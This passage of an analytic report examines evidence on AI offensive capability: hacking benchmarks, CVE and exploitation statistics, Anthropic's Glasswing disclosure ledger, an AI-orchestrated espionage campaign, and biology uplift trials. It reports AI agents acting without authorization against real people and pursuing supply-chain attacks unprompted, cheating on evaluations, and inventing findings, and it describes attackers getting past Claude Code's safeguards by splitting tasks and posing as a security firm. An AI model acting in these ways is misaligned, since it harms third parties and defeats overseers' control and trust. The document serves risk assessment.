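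However, GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploits. OpenAI took longer to catch up with that version, and CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, helps show how long. It requires a model to carry out an attack scenario from start to finish. Epoch AI collected scores for several developers, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds newer OpenAI models. For ExploitGym, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists results from autumn 2026.

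| Model | Developer | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1.7% | no score |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 13.4% | no score |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 17.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | no score | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 30.3% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 30.4% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 42.4% | 59% |
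| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | no score | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | no score | 0% |

ExploitGym scores are only roughly comparable over time, because its makers later removed some tasks and developers have used different time limits. But GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench and well ahead on ExploitGym. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was far ahead on both. OpenAI therefore caught up in less than five months, sooner than Anthropic's earliest estimate, and then took the lead on these tests.

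Open-weight models are further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the jump of April 2026. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months for October, which would put open models at about the level of Mythos Preview or slightly below it.

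Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so defenders have to prepare during the months it takes open models to catch up with closed ones. A leader's advantage over everyone with a large enough computer would last about as long.

### Attack compared with repair

DARPA's final is the best available test of both finding and repairing flaws. The teams patched 80% of the planted flaws they found (43 of 54), up from about 68% in the semifinal. In the earlier calculation, if both sides get better at searching, defenders eventually benefit as long as they repair more than half of the flaws they find, so 80% would be enough.

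But a patch written in a contest protects nobody until the software's maintainers accept it and users install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The contest's final also took place eight months before Mythos Preview and did not require teams to turn flaws into full exploits, the stage at which models have since improved most.

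Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that improvement has been uneven. On the current version of the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 triggered at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same rate as two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. But it gained full control of 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials.

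Similar models score much lower at repairing flaws. Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could fix flaws in real code. The model scored 59.8% for keeping the code working and 19.0% for security. This doesn't prove that AI is four or five times better at attack, because the tasks differ and Anthropic's attack scores come from models without safety filters, while Fable's filters may have blocked some legitimate repairs. A fair comparison would give one unfiltered model a set of flaws and ask it to exploit half of them and patch the other half.

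### Missing defenders and missing protections

AISI's test networks have no security staff watching for intruders, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The exploit tests have similar gaps. ExploitGym's standard version switches off several protections that real software normally has, and the Firefox test omits the barrier that confines a compromised web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which leaves more protections on. But in noze's table, Astra scores only 39% on a version made from flaws from June to August 2026. The newer flaws could be harder, or the model's training data may have included useful information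 about the older ones. Either way, the perfect score doesn't carry over to flaws that are new to the model.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test is closer to real conditions because it gives models a goal on current software and devices, without planting a flaw or a path to it. GPT-6 Astra completed 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed any in the hardest group. In a separate set of short tasks, Astra scored 52% at evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor, though it improved at almost everything else.

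Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had defined that level as the ability to develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Irregular and OpenAI may differ on how much protection counts as hardened. For example, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and gained control of the affected process, but one of the browser's main barriers was switched off for the test. An attacker would also need a way past that barrier to take over the browser in its ordinary configuration. Two days before OpenAI's overview, Anthropic had used different criteria to place Mythos 5.1 below its own level for fully autonomous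 attacks.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. AISI caps how much text a model can process on each task, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap on the simulated networks. But AISI has also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which can make a model look more able than it is.

### Breaking in and disabling a rival

On the means premise, the tests show that AI can break into particular systems, including some that experts had examined for decades. Stopping a rival's AI development is a much larger task. The attacker would have to break into a company whose security staff have nearly equal AI, destroy the model weights and every backup, and prevent the company from rebuilding on chips that still work. No published test includes this task.

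"Cooling Tower" comes closest to providing evidence of physical damage, since data centers also depend on industrial equipment. But 3 successes in 10 on a simulated, undefended site is much weaker than showing that AI could destroy guarded hardware. Astra also barely improved at evasion, which matters more for a decisive act than for ordinary crime because a rival that notices the attack can disconnect its machines or strike back.

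The success rates are also too low for a single attempt against several rivals. If an attacker had the newer Mythos Preview's 60% success rate against each of five rivals, and each attempt were independent, it would disable all five about 8% of the time, even with nobody defending. Later models would do better, but rivals would have later models too. OpenAI had a better model than Mythos Preview less than five months later.

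The means premise also requires that the AI be safe to use for the act, and the hacking tests produced some direct evidence against this. During a routine evaluation, AI agents took sustained action, which AISI had not authorized, against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An operator who wanted to disable only five companies could not rely on a model that picks additional targets during a test.

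## Software flaws and attacks recorded in the field

Laboratory tests of hacking mostly leave out the defenders. Records from real software reflect what happens when maintainers fix programs and users install the fixes while criminals and governments attack. These records are the most direct evidence on the offense premise, but they cover only the flaws and attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

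### From discovery to attack

When a researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs websites, by convention they tell the program's maintainers privately and give them a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a patch before the details become public. An authorized organization gives the flaw a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Website owners then have to install the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out how to use the flaw against sites that haven't been updated.

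A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the maintainers know about it. Once a patch is public, the flaw is an *n-day*, and it endangers only machines without the patch.

For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of the conventional 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that 90 days made sense when nobody else was likely to find the same flaw within that time. Now a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. A shorter window limits how long attackers can exploit a flaw they have also found, but it leaves maintainers less time to fix it.

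A software flaw that attackers have been seen using may go into a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one, and VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, keeps a larger one.

Neither the CVE list nor the catalogs measure harm. A CVE record can describe a bug that crashes a media player or one that exposes every patient record in a hospital. A flaw gets one catalog entry whether attackers used it against a single decoy or ten thousand companies.

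Catalogs also miss attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a health-record system that serves an estimated 200 million patients or more. Attackers began using five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of their receiving CVE numbers, and VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks in about three weeks (Baines 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). On December 4 CISA's catalog still listed no OpenEMR flaws.

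### Twice as many recorded flaws

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws for 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Most of the growth happened over the course of 2026. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 new flaws in January and 10,740 in August, according to The Record's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026).

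The number of reported software flaws was already rising before AI became good at finding them. Annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. At that rate, the total for 2026 would have been about 62,000. With six weeks of the year left, the actual count was already more than 35,000 above that.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions other causes: organizations clearing old backlogs, more advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub, and projects receiving sustained scrutiny for the first time. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, adds that more organizations may now issue CVE numbers.

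Anthropic's models account for little of the surge. By November 9, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVE records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Many people with many tools are finding flaws, whereas the locality premise would require this ability to be confined to the company with the best private model.

A high count can also mean that defenders are finding and fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Those flaws were in Microsoft's products before they were counted, and customers who install the updates are safer than before.

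### The same share of a larger number

According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of software flaws. If that share holds while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

It is less certain that the share really was constant. Catalogs list a flaw when someone reports an attack, which may be years after its publication, so the exploited flaws of one year are not simply a subset of the flaws recorded that year. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one count by the other, partly for this reason and partly because wider access to CVE numbers raises only the first count. The catalogs also disagree about how much exploitation has grown:

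| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by November 14 |
| Exploited flaws (VulnCheck) | 422, only those published in 2025 | 1,363 by November 13 |
| Exploited flaws (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| Exploited flaws (CISA's catalog) | 224 | 324 by November 27 |

The apparent tripling in VulnCheck's figures is unreliable because its 2025 figure, which CyberScoop reported, probably uses a narrower counting rule than its 2026 figure. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) calculates a 45% rise in CISA's catalog. Google's monthly average rose by about two-thirds, though Google itself estimates the growth at almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw being discovered*. The safest conclusion is that attackers exploited considerably more flaws in 2026, and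 that the number of exploited flaws grew no faster than the number of recorded flaws, and perhaps more slowly.

Exploitation may have sped up late in 2026. VulnCheck identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. If its November total was counted the same way, the pace then rose to nearly 200 a month.

Flaws that AI finds do not seem especially attractive to attackers. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. However, the sample favors that conclusion because it includes only flaws whose finders announced that they had used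 AI, and attackers who find flaws with AI keep quiet about it.

A steady share could also mean that attackers have more flaws than they can use. A criminal group with ten reliable ways into company networks gains little from an eleventh, and may be limited more by the number of people who can run attacks. In that case, the number of exploited flaws could jump when AI takes over more of the attackers' work, even if nobody finds new flaws.

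### A shorter race after disclosure

Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%, so attackers are getting faster mainly after a flaw becomes public. Google likewise attributes the growth in exploitation to rapid attacks on known flaws rather than to a large number of zero-days.

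In one defensive use of AI in early 2026, an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's announcement, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more groups followed within a week. The discovery gave BeyondTrust a chance to fix the flaw, but attackers also learned where to look from the announcement.

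Google's researchers consider it possible that attackers are using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of software. Published exploit code is a poor guide to how well AI works for attackers. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that AI had increased the number of supposed exploits on code-sharing sites, but that the most common reason VulnCheck's reviewers rejected one was that it contained no exploit code.

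In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that security teams rank flaws by evidence of attacks and by their own exposure, because severity scores alone no longer narrow the list enough. A CISA directive from June 2026 applies the same idea to US federal agencies and in the worst cases gives them three days to repair a flaw. But the credit-rating company Moody's found in October that organizations typically take three months to patch exploited flaws.

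### The Glasswing ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the best public record of how many AI-found flaws people repair. Alongside the work of its partner companies, Anthropic searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it reports. Garrity has reviewed the ledger several times for VulnCheck. The version of November 2, 2026 had 7,349 entries, which Poireault (2026) breaks down in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*:

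| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them (217 of 5,083). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number fixed had grown by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic's models had produced almost 12,000 more findings.

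Anthropic (2026), in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives a more favorable count of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only the entries marked "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repair. By this measure, repair had not stalled. The same dashboard had shown 421 patched flaws in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so maintainers released about 200 more patches in two months.

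But maintainers are far behind in fixing the flaws that have been found. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, as Coopersmith (2026) noted in a message to a security mailing list. Over the following five months or so, Anthropic reported about 650 more flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100 a month. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

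Many of the reports are recent, so 12% understates the share that maintainers will eventually repair. The May figure allows a rough correction, because by November maintainers had had more than five months to deal with those first 1,596 reports. If all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, the share repaired would be 39%. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for later reports, but it could be higher if many of the early reports were invalid.

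Both 12% and 39% are below the half that defenders have to repair in the 1,000-flaw model. If defenders repaired only 12% and both sides went from finding 50% of all flaws to finding 99%, the number of flaws open to attackers would rise from 470 to about 870.

However, some reports do not require a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 that he published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. If half of all the reports required no fix, about 25% of the remaining reports would have been patched, instead of 12% of the total.

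Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Of the findings that maintainers rated too, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings were real flaws, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, and it includes flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

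Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's Garrity is therefore wrong to treat the sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. He had found better evidence for this concern elsewhere in the ledger, in 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

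Human checking appears to be the main bottleneck. By October, Anthropic's models had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Cornelißen's website runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw and sends maintainers a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The site has an interest in advertising this result, but the result suggests that maintainers can fix most reported flaws if the reports are good and arrive slowly enough.

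The ledger also leaves out the software of Glasswing's corporate partners, which fix their own products without publishing every finding. A company like Microsoft can assign far more people to repairs than open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The overall share of flaws repaired is probably higher than the ledger's figure, but nobody has published it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

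Two of the year's 100,000 recorded flaws caused particular alarm. Both were critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found them in autumn 2026 using OpenAI and Google models and reported them to PHP's developers, but word leaked early. The developers shipped emergency fixes on October 21 (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, 2026).

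Website owners then had to install the fixes before attackers worked out how to use the flaws, and many people feared that AI would help the attackers get there first. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable by October 26, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

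A flaw in software this common is close to what the offense premise describes, since a single working exploit could reach a large part of the web. Defenders using AI found both flaws and had patches ready within the first days of public alarm. They could also make their sites harder to reach until they had updated them, a crude protection that the laboratory tests leave out. It is expensive, and a hospital or a power company may not be able to use it.

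Five days without mass attacks is encouraging but not conclusive. Attackers reached BeyondTrust's customers in four days, but half of all exploited flaws go 80 days or more before anyone exploits them. An attacker who wanted to spy on a few organizations would also avoid a mass attack, because it would prompt everyone else to update.

### Attacks run largely by AI

Catalogs of exploited flaws rarely record whether an attacker used AI. The best-known case of AI use became public because Anthropic was monitoring its own users. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

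The attackers used Claude Code. To get past its safeguards, they divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless and pretended to work for a security company. Claude explored the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

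The operation succeeded in only a small number of cases. If that means three to five, the success rate was between 10% and 17%. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered, so the attackers had to check its reports before relying on them.

Ars Technica reported in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that outside researchers doubted the operation was as new as Anthropic suggested. Hackers have used automated tools for decades, and Claude mostly relied on existing ones. Anthropic also published few technical details that other defenders could use to confirm its account. The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts individual actions, an ordinary scanning program that tests thousands of addresses also does most of the work in an attack that a person plans.

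Anthropic had described another case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Both cases involved models much weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. They don't show how common such attacks are, because an AI company can see only the attackers who use its own service, not those running open-weight models on private hardware.

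The cases still show how AI could increase the amount of crime without making any one attack more skillful. If people have to do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same group can attack five to ten times as many targets. At a 10% success rate, going from 30 attempts to 300 raises the number of break-ins from about three to about 30. Extra attempts help much less with a decisive act, because the attacker has to succeed against particular rivals and can't move on to easier victims.

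Some intrusions have come from tests rather than from attackers, including the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A backlog or a lasting advantage for attackers

The offense premise requires that attacks can cause catastrophic harm that defenses cannot contain, and the evidence from 2026 does not show this. Attackers exploited more flaws, and sooner after publication, while AI that could find such flaws was widely available. But exploitation did not grow faster than discovery, and the year's most alarming flaws led to no reported mass attack in the days after they were fixed.

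A backlog fits the evidence better. AI is finding decades of accumulated mistakes faster than people can check and repair them. It is still unclear whether the backlog is temporary. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, but developers keep adding new code, and each better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. If the backlog grew every month, it would eventually be hard to distinguish from a lasting advantage for attackers.

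Searching the same programs repeatedly would help tell these possibilities apart. If the backlog is temporary, each new model should find fewer serious flaws in a program whose maintainers have already repaired what earlier models found. Attackers should then exploit fewer flaws too, even with better models. If attackers have a lasting advantage, new models will keep finding as many serious flaws as before, and attacks will keep increasing even where maintainers repair most of the flaws reported to them.

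Researchers could also improve the repair figures by following all the flaws reported in one month and recording how many have a patch after six months and how many of the affected machines have installed it. Anthropic's shorter deadlines will provide a first comparison. Most of its reports from January 2027 will reach their deadlines by mid-March, and researchers should then be able to calculate from the ledger how many of them maintainers patched in time.

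## Studies of AI help with dangerous biology

A software company can send every customer a patch within hours, but protecting a population against a new virus takes months at best. So if AI makes any kind of attack too destructive for defenses to contain, a biological attack is a likely candidate. Biological attacks are extremely rare, so records of them provide little evidence, and researchers measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as web search.

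### Uplift compared with what

The measured uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose 30% of novices can write a sound laboratory plan with AI, 25% can with web search alone, and 5% can with neither. Success is then six times as likely with AI as with no tools, but only 1.2 times as likely as with web search. The smaller figure is the relevant one because anyone can already search the web. A trial also has to keep AI out of the comparison group, which has become harder now that search engines show AI answers above their results.

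Some trials have no group working without AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the American company Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Reflection's new model, Beam, and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, both of which are open-weight. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

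Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no participants worked with web search alone. It tests only the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from a model that is already public. The one high score also deserves more attention than the median of zero, because the danger comes from the few people who succeed.

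### Trials of planning and knowledge

Early trials found that AI helped little. RAND, an American policy research organization, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. RAND published the results in January 2024, but the models dated from the summer of 2023 and often refused to help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference in viability between plans made with and without a model. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time.

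In the same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. The trial used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the people who knew more seemed to gain more. Most later trials, however, studied novices.

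Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, when it asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Gupta and colleagues, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers about biology. But company trials in this period could have as few as 8 to 10 participants, which is too few to estimate the size of the effect, though perhaps enough for a company deciding whether to be careful.

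*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains, from a trial of novices on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical backgrounds worked on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. Novices who could use several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

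The 4.16 figure may be a ratio of odds, since Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold gain as the most extreme on any single test. If so, the gains are still large. A novice who would get 10% of the answers right without AI would get about 32% right with it, and one who would get 30% right would get about 64%.

Experts had taken four of the same tests with the internet but no AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI outscored them on three of the four. This comparison doesn't show that AI makes a novice as capable as an expert who also uses it.

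The study probably understated the uplift from AI on one long task, because every novice received the published paper containing the central method and the group without AI didn't have to find it. The safeguards had little effect, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used to cause harm.

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial and found no material uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues collected 527 usable entries, about 140 of them in biology, from people with a little relevant training. One group planned an attack using web search, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third used web search on the first day and the model to revise the plan on the second. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved AI.

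Amazon counted uplift as material only if AI improved both new and revised plans on the same measure. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures, and at least a tenth of the scale. A rule this strict rarely produces false alarms, but it can miss real uplift. If AI greatly improved new plans but not revised ones, the result would still be "no material uplift".

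The two trials also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues mostly used questions with a correct answer, which an AI can be very good at. Amazon's participants had to produce a plan covering everything from getting materials to avoiding the police, and one bad step can ruin such a plan. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans. They also estimated how likely the plans were to cause mass casualties, and the lowest average estimate was 2.6%.

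Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a trial published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available points with AI and 37% with only the internet. But the virology protocols that participants wrote with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of Anthropic's results. *CB Threat Models*, another part of that summary, reports that no participant in an attack-planning trial produced a plan that was both credible and greatly improved by the model.

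### The Active Site trial

A good plan can still fail in the laboratory, for example if someone contaminates a sample or doesn't notice that the cells are dying. Active Site, a research organization, tested laboratory work with 153 people who had almost no experience of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer.

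The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working in a fully equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the web, but AI was blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

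| Success rate | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Three core tasks, organizers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI completed the three core tasks 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit anything from AI reducing the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. So few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against the very large uplift some people feared, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

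The partial results favor AI more clearly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps a larger share of the AI group succeeded. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which they had specified in advance.

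Completion rates were low even though participants did not have to find a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they practiced the tasks separately instead of carrying out one continuous project. A novice working alone in secret would face all of these difficulties as well, with or without AI.

There appear to be no published results from randomized bench trials of 2026 models. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials of more capable models. The best current evidence about hands-on uplift comes from models well over a year old.

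### Models that outscore virologists

Active Site ran its trial because models were already beating experts on written tests. The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in April 2025 (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Virologists wrote its 279 questions about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. In the usual format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16.

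OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the top model scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%. Model scores have since risen.

| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Virologists' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | With images | 43.8% | 22.1% |
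| Claude Opus 5 | With images | 55% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With images | 59% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | With images | 58% | 22.1% |
| Beam (open weights) | Text only | 52% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | Text only | 56.4% | 21.1% |

The best score rose by about 15 points in roughly a year and a half, and Anthropic's newest model did no better than the one before it, so these results don't look like a jump. Scores may also be close to the highest the test can usefully measure, since some questions may be ambiguous or have disputed answers.

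Open-weight models seem to have almost caught up on this test, although the scores for text-only questions are not strictly comparable with the others. The similar scores count against the locality premise for this kind of knowledge. Most open-weight models are also released with weak safeguards. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, only three of 13 open-weight models refused more than 36% of high-risk biology requests.

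*ABC-Bench* (2026) goes beyond questions and gives AI agents tasks that combine biology with programming. The leading models match or exceed experts on these tasks. In a related experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. If such robots become common, a novice may be able to avoid some of the hands-on work that most participants in the Active Site trial failed at.

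### High scores and weak results at the bench

The obvious explanation for the gap is hands-on skill, which biologists call *tacit knowledge* because it is hard to put into words. The Active Site participants gave some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like when done properly. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

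A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that bad advice was also to blame. It examined participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which people first had to choose materials and a method, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. Only 29 people used a combination in their last attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

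Better advice could therefore have made a real difference. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable combination and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The team expects that a new trial could find greater uplift.

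Users also get less help from AI than it can provide. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices with access to them. An expert writing a test question includes the relevant details and uses the right terms, but a novice may not know which details matter or recognize a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use would probably not have been enough.

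Real laboratory data is also messier than test data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw results, partly because benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers can miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

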